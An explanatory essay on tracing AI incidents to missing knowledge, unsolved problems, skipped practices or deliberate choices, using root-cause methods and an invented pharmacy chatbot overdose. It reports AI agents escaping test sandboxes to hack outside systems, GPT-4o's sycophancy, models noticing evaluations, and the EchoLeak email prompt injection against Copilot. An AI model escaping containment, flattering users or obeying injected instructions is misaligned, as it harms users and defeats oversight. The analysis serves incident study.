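# Tracing AI incidents to missing knowledge or to skipped known practices

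## The question and the background it needs

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system caused, or nearly caused, harm. When one becomes public, an investigator can ask whether anybody knew how to prevent it. In some cases nobody did, and in others the developer left a known remedy unused. The answer matters beyond the single case because people who worry about AI disagree about where the danger comes from. Some think it persists because hard technical problems remain unsolved, so they give priority to research. Others think developers already know many measures that would lower the risk and do not apply them, so they give priority to getting companies to act, whether through law, public pressure or agreement among the companies.

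The technical case depends on alignment, the task of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers intend. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025), who worked at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, judged current models to be fairly well aligned but still expected trouble. People correct today's models by reading their output and marking what is wrong, which stops working once the output is too complex for a person to follow. A model may also behave well in tests for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently in situations that nobody can check. In *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, Gioino (2026) reported that a former OpenAI researcher warned at a New York City Council hearing that safety fixes may be "duct tape that will fall off later".

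Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, mainly blames AI developers for not doing the necessary engineering work. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Huang saw two engineering problems in the incident, which were isolating the agents properly during testing and telling them which ways of reaching their objective are off limits. Huang said companies should not ship a product they cannot control. He estimates that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, while most AI labs put 80% into capability. Nvidia sells chips to those labs, so Huang has an interest in the problems being manageable. Hubinger calls the second problem unsolved, and Huang's description of it as engineering does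 not show that anyone knows how to solve it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, drew the opposite lesson from the same break-in, citing it as evidence of a gap between goal alignment and value alignment, according to Park (2026) in *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist Says No Lab Has Solved Alignment*. This is roughly the difference between a system that pursues its goal and one that respects the values behind that goal.

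The usual explanation for why a company leaves a known measure unused is competition. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders say the race between labs, companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety. More than 1,300 lab employees signed a letter that describes intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone. Huang rejected that premise too, saying that nobody is pushing the labs to ship untested products.

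Incidents may help settle the matter, because each is a past event with dates and documents, so one can ask what the developer knew and could have done when it released or ran the system. A failure that was unknown at the time, or a known problem without a reliable remedy, favours the technical view, while a documented remedy that the developer skipped favours the other. This evidence is limited because Hubinger's argument mostly concerns models more capable than those that have failed so far. Even the simpler task of finding the cause of a past failure requires some idea of how these systems work and where a fault can enter.

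### How a chatbot is made and changed

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is built on a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train the model on a huge amount of text. The model predicts what comes next in a passage, and a program then adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the prediction closer to the actual text. After very many such steps, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. This stage doesn't favour helpful answers over rude or false ones, because the training text contains all of them.

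Post-training, the next stage, shapes how the model behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps. The developer first trains the model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models, then uses reinforcement learning. In this second step, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A reward signal can represent almost anything the developer can quantify. OpenAI's list includes whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave.

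The relative weight of the signals matters as much as the choice of them. Suppose that two signals, accuracy and user approval, each score an answer from 0 to 1. In this invented example, a frank answer gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy carries 80% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.66. If accuracy carries only 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.78 to 0.60, and training pushes the model towards flattery. The order flips when the weight on accuracy drops below 62.5%. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting a flattering model. Developers choose the examples and scores, then have to find out what behaviour results, which is one reason a model can surprise the people who built it.

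After a model is trained, the developer still gives it instructions through a system prompt, a standing text that software inserts before every conversation and that the user normally does not see. It may set the chatbot's name and tone, or list subjects to avoid. The developer can change it without retraining the model, and new conversations then use the edited text. Editing the system prompt is therefore the quickest way to fix a misbehaving chatbot, but it can also easily break one that was working.

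More software surrounds the model. Some of it stores facts about a user from earlier conversations, and some screens for harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that check a model's inputs and outputs in real time, slower programs that re-examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of the accumulated logs. Other software lets a model act by running commands or operating other programs, and a model that can do this is called an agent. Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to have no route to the outside. If an agent gets out, the fault may lie in the model, the sandbox, or both.

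A chatbot also changes after launch. OpenAI released five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year, each with new post-training. Engineers typically test many small adjustments one by one and then combine them into a new version, which can behave in ways that none of the adjustments did alone. If an update goes wrong, the developer can roll it back, returning users to the previous version. Rollback is slower than editing a prompt. When OpenAI had to undo an update in April 2025, it changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night and started the rollback on Monday. The rollback took around 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable.

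### How developers check a model before release

OpenAI's account also lists the checks that a new version went through as of May 2025. Most are evaluations, which are scored sets of test questions that engineers run on the model before any user sees it. They cover mathematics, coding, general usefulness and personality. Safety evaluations test whether the model would help a malicious user do harm and how it answers questions on topics such as suicide and health.

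A release test is an evaluation that the company has given the power to stop a release. OpenAI's release tests dealt mostly with malicious users. The company also measured hallucination (the confident statement of falsehoods) and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to block a launch. Anyone tracing the cause of an incident has to distinguish the mistake of never measuring a fault from that of measuring it without letting the result affect the release decision.

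People also test models. Experienced staff talk to each new version to see whether anything seems off, in sessions OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". In red-teaming, testers inside or outside the company try to make the model misbehave. OpenAI reserved red-teaming for its most advanced models and for products with risky new features, so it could release an ordinary update without it.

The next step is an A/B test on real users. A small group gets the new version while everyone else keeps the old one, and the developer compares the two on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, stated preferences and patterns of use. These measures show whether people like the new version, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it is good for them. A staged release then widens access step by step, so that a fault reaches few people before somebody notices it. The stages can be short. OpenAI began releasing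 its April 2025 update on a Thursday and reached all users the next day.

All of these checks can miss failures. Sidhu and colleagues point out that testing before release covers the failures developers anticipate, under controlled conditions, while real use brings attacks and uses that nobody planned for. Hubinger adds that models show signs of getting better at telling when they are being evaluated, which makes good behaviour in evaluations less informative. Monitoring after release catches only some of what testing misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. Clean test results therefore do not prove that a later failure was unforeseeable, because somebody may have foreseen it without writing a test for it.

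### What counts as an AI incident

The two main definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count. The AI Incident Database, a public archive that began as a spreadsheet in 2018, uses the broader definition. The database's *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026) explains that it chose the word "incident" because "accident" and "failure" leave out intentional harm, while "hazard" and "vulnerability" do not describe events. Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026) defines an incident as an event of alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The definition says "alleged" because the editors record public claims and do not rule on them. To decide whether the system played a part, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without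 it. The system need not be the only or main cause.

The guide counts an event as near harm only if the system helped set off a chain of events that could easily have ended in harm, and something outside the system interrupted it. For example, a robot might move dangerously until a worker cuts the power. An event usually doesn't count if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because the built-in safeguard worked.

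The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts an event as an AI incident only if it causes actual harm. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) lists four kinds of harm: injury or damage to health, including psychological harm; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect basic rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. It classes events that could plausibly have led to such harm, including near misses, separately as "AI hazards". The definition covers harm from developing a system as well as from using it, so an agent that does damage during testing can cause an incident before its developer has released anything. Laws that require companies to report incidents mostly define them more narrowly.

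The broader definition works better for a study of causes, because whether a dangerous chain of events ends in injury often depends on luck, such as whether a worker is standing near the switch. The design decision behind it is the same either way. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries routinely collect near misses and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Harm and near misses are hard to tell apart in public reports. When coders classified 100 records in the AI Incident Database, they found harm in 41 and a near miss in 15, and could not tell in the other 44.

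Incidents are also hard to count. A faulty update that reaches millions of people could count as one incident or many, and there is no agreed rule for deciding.

### Five groups of cases

Five groups of incidents have left enough evidence to seriously investigate their causes. In February 2023 Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, produced threats and declarations of love in conversations with early users. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic. It flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations in May 2025 and posted antisemitic remarks that July. Families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, over suicides that followed long exchanges with a chatbot, including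 deaths in 2024 and 2025. In 2026 AI agents broke into outside computer systems while being tested. OpenAI disclosed an incident involving Hugging Face in July. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) recounts Google's announcement in September that Gemini models had hacked three companies in May.

These incidents stand out because the public can learn an unusual amount about what led to them from developers' explanations, court filings, and the work of outside researchers and investigators, though other incidents may have done more harm. Most incidents are less well documented. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a collection that software compiles from news articles. A news article can establish that a chatbot gave dangerous advice without covering which tests the developer ran or who approved the release.

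## What it means to find the root cause of an AI failure

An investigator who has a developer's test results and approval records still has to decide what counts as a cause. Investigators usually apply a counterfactual test, asking whether the incident would have happened without a given factor. If so, the factor is only background. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a textbook chapter on incident investigation, uses this test to separate causal factors from other circumstances.

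An invented case shows how many factors pass the test. An online pharmacy runs a chatbot that answers questions from the leaflets of the medicines it sells. One night the pharmacy updates the language model behind the chatbot. The next morning a father asks how much syrup to give his daughter, who weighs 12 kilograms. The dose is 10 milligrams per kilogram, so she needs 120 milligrams. The syrup comes in two strengths, 10 and 20 milligrams per millilitre, and the father says he has the stronger one, so the right answer is 6 millilitres. The chatbot tells him 12, the right amount for the weaker syrup, and the girl gets twice the dose she should.

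If the pharmacy had kept the old model, the answer would probably have been correct. Software that compared the answer with a dose table would have blocked it. If the manufacturer had sold only one strength, there would have been no strengths to confuse, and if the father had read the label, he might have noticed the mistake. The overdose also would not have happened if the girl had not been ill, though no report would list her illness as a cause. Most of these factors were necessary for the overdose, but none was enough alone. Dekker, who writes on human error, describes accidents in general this way in *The Field Guide* (2017) and concludes that they have no root or primary cause.

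The test can also miss causes. Suppose the pharmacy's stored leaflet for the stronger syrup had a misprint that gave the weaker strength. The chatbot would still have said 12 millilitres if either the misprint or the model's mistake had been absent, so the simple test identifies neither as a cause. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a theory of "actual causality" for such cases. Roughly, under this theory a factor can also be a cause if it would have made the difference in the other's absence.

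Another weakness is that the investigator has to guess what people would have done. A missing check, for example, is a cause only if somebody would have acted on its result. Barroso (2026), in *The Case of the Misnamed Cities*, analysed an incident in which Google Maps showed some American cities with the word "(balance)" after their names, a label from a census dataset that reviewers had passed without noticing the problem. Barroso points out that better reviewing might not have prevented the incident, because managers could have overridden a failed review.

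### Where to stop asking why

Investigators often trace causes backwards with "five whys", a method Toyota made popular. They ask why the incident happened, then why that cause arose, and continue for about five rounds. In the pharmacy case, the questions can follow two branches.

| Round | Following the model | Following the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Why did the girl get a double dose? Her father followed the chatbot's answer. | Why did the girl get a double dose? Her father followed the chatbot's answer. |
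| 2 | Why was the answer wrong? The chatbot used the strength of the weaker syrup. | Why did a wrong answer reach him? No software compared it with a dose table. |
| 3 | Why did it use that strength? The new model mixed up the two leaflets, which the old one rarely did. | Why was there no comparison? The old model made so few dosing errors that staff saw no need. |
| 4 | Why does the new model mix them up? Its post-training changed how it handles long inputs. | Why did staff not know that the new model made more errors? Nobody tried dosing questions on it before the switch. |
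| 5 | Why did post-training have that effect? Nobody knows. | Why did nobody try them? The pharmacy's rules treat a model update as routine maintenance, which needs no test. |

Both branches give true accounts. The first ends in behaviour that nobody can explain, so investigators who follow it will blame the model in their report. The second ends in a missing check, and asking "why?" once more would lead to the managers who wrote the rules.

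Nancy Leveson regards the choice between such endings as arbitrary. An investigator can always add an earlier event, so in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) she calls where the chain starts "a purely pragmatic question". Rasmussen, in *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, likewise says that finding causes after an accident depends on a pragmatic "stop-rule". Barroso lists some rules people use in practice. They stop at a familiar cause, at one they can do something about, at a human being, where information runs out, or at a politically acceptable answer. Any of these rules could determine where a developer's report on its own incident stops.

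Investigators also choose how to link events. In 1995 an American Airlines plane crashed near Cali, Colombia. The pilot had typed R into the flight computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo, which the approach chart labelled R. In the computer, R stood for a different beacon, and the plane turned towards mountains. Leveson gives seven explanations of the pilot's action, each of which fully accounts for it. They include the pilot's failure to verify the new course, the mismatch between chart and computer, the airline's training, and the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases.

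For the purpose of prevention, a root cause is the cause at which an investigation stops because changing it would have prevented the incident and would prevent similar ones. A contributing factor is a condition that made the incident more likely or worse but was not enough to cause it on its own.

The 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, shows why the definition has to mention similar incidents. The leak started because somebody left out a metal disk while washing a pipe. But the company had already cut refrigeration, maintenance and staff, and a similar leak had happened the year before. Leveson argues that if the missing disk had not triggered the disaster, something else would have. Inserting the disk would have prevented that night's leak, but it would not have made the plant safe.

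By this definition, the pharmacy's rule on updates is a root cause, because a test before each switch would also catch other dosing errors. The sale of two strengths is a contributing factor. The model's tendency to mix up leaflets could be a second root cause, since removing it would prevent similar overdoses, but nobody yet knows what to change.

### Methods from other industries

Regulators have begun to ask AI developers for this kind of analysis before there is an agreed way to do it. A 2025 draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI committed developers to a root cause analysis of serious incidents. Older industries have several methods for such an analysis, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that the EU had not described how to conduct one.

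A fault tree starts with the harmful event at the top and lists the conditions that would produce it underneath, joined by AND if all are needed or OR if any one is enough. The analyst then breaks down each condition the same way, stopping at events simple enough to count or fix. In the pharmacy tree, the overdose happens only if the chatbot gives a wrong dose AND no check stops it AND the father follows the advice. The wrong dose can come from the model mixing up the leaflets OR from a misprinted leaflet.

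The analyst then looks for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that produce the harm. This tree has two. One consists of the model's mix-up, the missing check and the father's trust, and the other has the misprint instead of the mix-up. The missing check is in both, so adding a check blocks both routes, while repairing the model blocks only one. If the model gets 6% of such questions wrong and a check misses 5% of wrong answers, wrong answers reach customers on 0.06 × 0.05, or 0.3%, of these questions. This holds only if the check catches mix-ups at least as well as other errors, which a second language model might not do because it might misread the same leaflets.

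Engineers mostly use fault trees before an accident, to work out what could go wrong. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) applies Halpern and Pearl's theory to these trees so that analysts can also use them to work out why something did go wrong. Leveson objects that all such methods are built from events, so they easily leave out causes that are not events, such as a weak safety culture or pressure from management.

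Aviation investigators deal with this by looking for causes at fixed levels of an organisation. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, set out a scheme, known as HFACS, that grew out of more than 300 naval aviation accidents. It has four levels, which run backwards from the crash:

- Unsafe acts are the errors and rule violations of the crew.
- Preconditions are the circumstances that made those acts likelier, such as fatigue or poor communication.
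- Unsafe supervision includes poor training, badly planned operations and a supervisor's failure to correct a known problem.
- Organisational influences include budgets, working climate and official procedures.

The scheme makes it harder for investigators to end their search at the pilot. In 1982 an airliner crashed into the Potomac River near Washington after the captain repeatedly dismissed the first officer's warnings about the engine instruments. Shappell and Wiegmann ask whether the people who paired a dominant captain with a junior colleague were equally responsible. They also say that investigators who find a routine violation must look further up the supervisory chain for whoever tolerated it.

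In the pharmacy, the wrong answer corresponds to the unsafe act, and the two similar leaflets are a precondition. The untested switch is a failure of supervision, and the rule that allowed it is an organisational influence. If a pharmacist had reported earlier mix-ups and a manager had left the chatbot running, that would be a failure to correct a known problem, which is close to what a skipped practice means for an AI developer. The lower levels apply less well to AI, because a language model does not get tired or ill.

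Leveson's systems approach treats safety as a matter of control. Each layer, from the operator to the regulator, is supposed to enforce certain limits, and an accident means the layers together failed to enforce them. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* takes students through such an investigation. The analyst names the hazard and the limit that should have held, starts with the physical events, and adds layers of control until they explain the failure. For each layer, the analyst records its responsibilities, what it did that was unsafe, what the people in it wrongly believed, and the context that made their decisions seem reasonable.

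The worked example is Comair flight 5191, which took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. The runway was too short. Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot, found that the crew believed they were on the correct runway, and that construction had changed the taxi route so that it did not match their chart. The airport had faxed the airline a notice, but the airline's internal processes left it out of the crew's papers. The controller, who was handling both the tower and the radar alone, cleared the plane for take-off without confirming where it was. The Federal Aviation Administration had said verbally that two people should do those jobs, but had not put this in its official staffing policy or confirmed that the airport complied.

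Barroso applied both styles of analysis to the Google Maps incident. The conventional analysis found two root causes, an evaluation tool that could not detect wrong city names and an import policy that did not say which states to sample. The systems analysis also explained why the policy had not changed. Problems in earlier datasets had been spread evenly, so the team believed its policy would catch any problem, but this time the wrong names were concentrated in a few states. A systems analysis is useful for judging whether somebody ignored a known risk, because it records what people believed before they knew the outcome. However, it produces a long list of findings with no obvious ranking and requires internal information that outsiders seldom have.

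AI developers had made little public use of such methods by mid-2025. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies a forward-looking version of Leveson's approach. It found that the leading companies did not describe in detail any structured way of identifying hazards.

### Tracing the cause of an AI agent's failure

Ezell and colleagues adapted the aviation approach to AI agents. They sort possible causes into three types and identify the records needed to test for each. The third column below applies their scheme to the pharmacy chatbot.

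| Type of cause | What it covers | In the pharmacy case | Records that test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, and the software around the model | New post-training, no filter on doses | System prompts, change logs, system documentation, logs from the surrounding software |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | Two similar leaflets in the input | The user's messages, retrieved documents, tool versions and errors |
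| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | Reading the strength from the wrong leaflet | The model's written reasoning, its answers and its actions |

System factors can explain whole classes of incidents. Ezell and colleagues give examples including GPT-4o's sycophancy and Grok's "white genocide" posts. Cognitive errors are closest to the harm and arise from the other two types. The term describes visible flaws in an agent's behavior, without assuming that the agent thinks as people do.

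Ezell and colleagues' main case, a vulnerability called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how much finding a root cause depends on the available records. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data. Researchers found the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the software around the model had failed to filter the instructions, but not whether the model had mistaken them for a user's request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Those two errors may need different remedies. To determine which occurred, an investigator would want the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's written reasoning and the documentation of Microsoft's defences. Even the written reasoning can mislead, because it doesn't always match the process that produced the answer.

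Such records may not survive. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that the companies would store nothing. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) want insurers to encourage or require structured forensic reports before they settle major claims. This would give companies a financial reason to keep the evidence.

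The framework has no category for management, which makes it harder to tell missing knowledge from neglect. An investigator using it would record that the pharmacy's chatbot had no dose filter, but not who decided against one. Sidhu and colleagues list the records that would show this, including documented safeguards, registers of the risks a company has accepted, and the routes by which staff approve a change or raise a concern.

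Outsiders without these records can still work from published reports. *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents* (Mylius, 2024) proposed using language models to read incident reports and infer possible causes. Sidhu and colleagues describe this as a form of fault-tree analysis. A program can process thousands of reports and add up the results. But if a report does not mention the developer's tests, the model can only fill that branch of the tree with plausible guesses, so the output is a set of hypotheses. Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, says in *Can Claude Fix Itself* that language models still struggle to tell causation from correlation in this kind of work. *Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI* (2026) proposes a more modest role, in which the model suggests further causes and a human analyst controls the tree.

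### When the same question gets different answers

All of these methods assume a failure has a chain of causes to find. But software usually picks each piece of a language model's answer partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. A 2026 post on the engineering blog tianpan.co argues that the last "why?" then has no useful answer. Saying that the model happened to pick a bad word may be true, but it doesn't suggest a repair or make anyone responsible for one.

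The best reply is to look for what changed the failure rate. Another post on tianpan.co recommends logging features of a system's outputs over time, such as length and refusal rate, so engineers can see a shift even when no single answer explains it. Investigators can also rerun an incident if they have the full input, the exact model version, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses text. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep this information for that reason.

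Suppose the pharmacy puts the father's question to each version of the model 1,000 times. The old version gives a wrong dose twice and the new one 60 times. If the update fixed none of the old version's errors, about 58 of the 60 wrong answers are due to the update. The probability that the old version would not have given the girl's father a wrong dose is then 58/60, or 97%. If the old version had been wrong 40 times, the probability would be only 20/60, or 33%, and blaming the update would probably be a mistake. The same reruns can measure how many wrong answers a dose check would have stopped, and neither calculation requires knowing why the model mixes up leaflets.

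Failure rates do not fully replace an explanation, because the pharmacy still can't tell which untested questions the new model gets wrong. Leveson describes a similar problem with the high-pressure steam engines of the early nineteenth century. Their boilers often exploded, and added safety devices did not help because engineers did not fully understand what happened inside them. Accident rates fell only after engineers worked out how steam forms, well after the middle of the century. The pharmacy is better off because it can check answers against a dose table without knowing how the model works, but no such table exists for much of what people ask chatbots.

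## Unknown failures, unsolved problems and skipped practices

The pharmacy chatbot's overdose had two root causes that call for different remedies. Nobody knew how to stop the new model from mixing up leaflets, whereas the pharmacy could easily have tested the update before switching to it. Four definitions help to sort such causes:

- An unknown failure mode is a way of failing that neither the developer nor the published field had described when the developer decided to release or run the system.
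- A known but unsolved problem is a way of failing that somebody had described, but for which nobody knew a measure that would prevent it reliably.
- A skipped practice is a documented, affordable measure, known to reduce the failure, that the developer did not use or overrode.
- A deliberate choice is a case in which the developer wanted the behaviour, or something close to it, and accepted the risk.

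Missing knowledge covers both unknown failure modes and known but unsolved problems. People who argue about AI risk usually contrast missing knowledge with skipped practices, but this contrast leaves out deliberate choice.

In *Toward a theory of medical fallibility* (1975), the philosophers Gorovitz and MacIntyre described a similar contrast in medicine. They wrote that scientists trace every error either to ignorance or to ineptitude, by which they meant wilfulness or negligence. But wilfulness and negligence need different remedies. A developer that forgot a test may welcome a checklist, but one that wanted the behaviour will ignore it. Suppose the pharmacy told its chatbot to always state a dose and never refer anyone to a pharmacist, because customers dislike being sent away. If the managers knew that some of those doses would be wrong, the overdose resulted from a deliberate choice.

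### Who knew, and when

Each label depends on what people knew by the decision date, the day the developer decided to release the system, change it or leave it running. A chatbot has many decision dates because, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* points out, one that was safe at launch may become harmful later. In the pharmacy, the night of the update is a decision date. If a customer had reported a wrong dose at eight the next morning and the pharmacy had left the chatbot on, eight o'clock would be another decision date.

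The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) takes a similar approach. It covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That includes knowledge that emerged while the manufacturer still controlled the product, for example because it could supply updates. A developer that can still update its chatbot therefore can't rely only on what people knew at launch.

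The label also depends on whether it is based on what this developer knew, what the leading developers knew or what the field had published. The Court of Justice of the European Union drew similar distinctions in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), when it interpreted an earlier version of the same defence. The European Commission had complained that, under British law, the defence depended only on what a producer of similar products might be expected to discover. The court held that the European rule concerned the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the particular producer knew or the usual standards of its industry. It dismissed the complaint anyway, because the Commission had not shown that British courts would depart from that rule when applying British law.

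A court has to choose one standard, but someone studying causes can record separately whether the failure was known to the developer, to its rivals and in published work. If published work had described the failure and the developer had not noticed, the developer needed to read more. If only rival companies knew, somebody needed to share the information. If the developer's own staff knew, the investigator needs to find out what the company did about it. A failure is labelled known if either this developer or published work had described it. Rivals' private knowledge does not count, because this developer could not have learned of it, but their ordinary practice is good evidence that a measure was affordable.

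Sometimes people in the company have the knowledge, but it has not reached those who make the decisions. *None too solid*, an article on medical ignorance, lists the things we do not know we know as one kind of ignorance. If one engineer had seen the chatbot mix up leaflets but the manager who approved updates had not heard about it, the developer still knew about the failure.

Investigators must also decide how exact an earlier description has to be for a failure to count as known. In 1988 part of the cabin roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. Engineers had studied metal fatigue since the nineteenth century, but the industry believed that cracks too small to see could not grow to a dangerous length between inspections. In this plane, many tiny cracks along a row of rivets joined up. Knowing about fatigue in general had not led engineers to expect this. A warning that chatbots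 may cause harm is likewise too vague to make a particular failure known. A failure can reasonably count as known if a competent engineer could have written a test for it from the description.

### Five questions in order

An investigator can reach a label by asking these questions about each cause:

1. Had the developer or the published field described this way of failing by the decision date? If not, it was an unknown failure mode, and the investigator can stop.
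2. Did anyone know of a measure that reduces it? If not, it was a known but unsolved problem, and only the last question remains.
3. Could this developer have afforded the measure at that date? If not, the problem was unsolved for this developer, and the investigator should record cost as the reason.
4. Did the developer use the measure? If it did not, or overrode it, this was a skipped practice. If it used the measure properly and the failure happened anyway, the problem was known but unsolved.
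5. Did the developer want the behaviour, or something close to it, and accept the risk? If so, this was a deliberate choice, even if the developer also skipped a practice.

An unknown failure mode ends the questioning because a developer cannot accept a risk that nobody has described.

Published catalogues help to show which measures people knew about. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected 831 measures from 13 existing frameworks, in categories that include testing, staged release and monitoring. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works*, extended that catalogue with responses to real incidents. They found explicit responses in 6,893 of the 9,705 news articles they searched. But a catalogue entry shows only that somebody proposed or tried a measure. The measure counts as a skipped practice only if there is also evidence that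 it reduces the failure.

Affordability covers money, staff time and lost usefulness, but it should not cover losing a lead over competitors. Otherwise, a company in a close race could call almost any delay unaffordable, and the classification would hide the behaviour that critics of the race complain about.

In the pharmacy case, engineers already knew that language models misread documents and that a test with dosing questions would reveal many such errors. Nobody at the pharmacy wanted wrong doses, and the test would have taken little time or money, but the pharmacy did not run it on the update. The failure to test the update therefore counts as a skipped practice.

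Some failures happen even when everybody does everything right. Gorovitz and MacIntyre argued that ignorance and ineptitude do not explain all errors, because even a doctor who knew every general principle could not fully predict an individual patient. Their example was smallpox vaccination, which harmed about one person in 1,200, and doctors could not predict whom. They concluded that "injury is no proof of culpability". Minogue (1982) objected in *Error, Malpractice, and the Problem of Universals* that this view makes some errors a necessary result of reasoning from experience, and thought this had counterintuitive consequences.

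By the definitions above, the vaccine reactions were a known but unsolved problem. If Gorovitz and MacIntyre are right, more research will never solve some problems, even though calling them "unsolved" may suggest that it would. The same limit may apply to some chatbot harms, since a developer knows much less about a user than a doctor knows about a patient.

### Hard cases

If only one obscure paper had described a failure, that knowledge might not count as accessible. The European court's adviser on the 1997 case would have counted a study in an international English-language journal as accessible, but not one by an academic in Manchuria, published in Chinese in a journal that did not circulate outside the region. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, online search and translation have largely removed this obstacle, and the difficulty now is volume. A search for measles and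 encephalitis would have found a few hundred papers in 2000, but found tens of thousands by the time of the article, many of them unreliable.

Finding the paper is therefore not enough, because the developer also needed a reason to believe it. A failure described in one paper that nobody had cited or repeated is best treated as unknown, unless the developer's staff had read or written it. AI developers have less excuse than most for missing a credible warning, since their own products can search thousands of papers.

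A measure that only halves the failure rate still counts as a practice, because it is known to reduce the failure. If the pharmacy's new model gives 60 wrong doses in 1,000 answers and a warning in the system prompt would cut that to 30, leaving out the warning is a skipped practice. The remaining 30 are a known but unsolved problem. The warning would have had only a one in two chance of stopping the girl's overdose, so the overdose does not count as preventable, which would require that the measure would probably have stopped it. Three such measures, working independently, would leave 7.5 wrong doses in 1,000 and would have had an 87.5% chance of stopping the overdose, so a developer that skipped all three could not defend itself by pointing out that each was weak.

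An incident can also count as a skipped practice when the test that would have caught it did not exist but could have been built without any new discovery. Even if nobody had published a set of dosing questions for pharmacy chatbots, a pharmacist could have written 200 of them in a day. Running questions on a new model before release is standard practice, and the pharmacy skipped it. If the model had failed only when a leaflet contained a rare symbol that nobody had connected with errors, building the test would have required a discovery, and the label would be unknown failure mode.

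A developer that quickly builds such a test after an incident shows that the test took little work, but not that anyone would have thought of it before. Similarly, under the European directive, a product is not defective merely because a better version or an update came out later.

A developer may also apply a practice badly. Suppose the pharmacy had a dose check, but its table left out the stronger syrup. The investigator should then look at what the documented practice includes. Any sensible instructions for a dose check would require covering every product the pharmacy sells, so the pharmacy skipped part of the practice. If it had followed the instructions fully and the check had still missed the error, the problem would be known but unsolved.

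Single slips are harder to classify. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, broke off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. Downer's *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* attributes this to a simple and preventable error in manufacturing or maintenance. People already knew how to attach the panel properly. Since people sometimes forget steps, the investigator should ask whether the organisation had the usual second check to catch a slip.

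The last hard case is a new combination of changes, each of which was safe alone. As Ezell and colleagues note, OpenAI explained GPT-4o's sycophancy this way, writing that its changes "had looked beneficial individually" but may have caused the sycophancy together. A developer needs to test only the combination it releases, even though ten changes can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, too many to test thoroughly. The failure counts as a skipped practice if somebody had already described it and the developer did not test the final version for it, and as an unknown failure mode if nobody had described it.

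### The objection that a developer can always decline to release

Critics can object that a developer always has the option of not releasing a system. Everybody knows about this option, it needs no engineering, and it would have prevented every incident that followed a release. Under the definitions above, all those incidents would then be attributed to skipped practices and none to missing knowledge.

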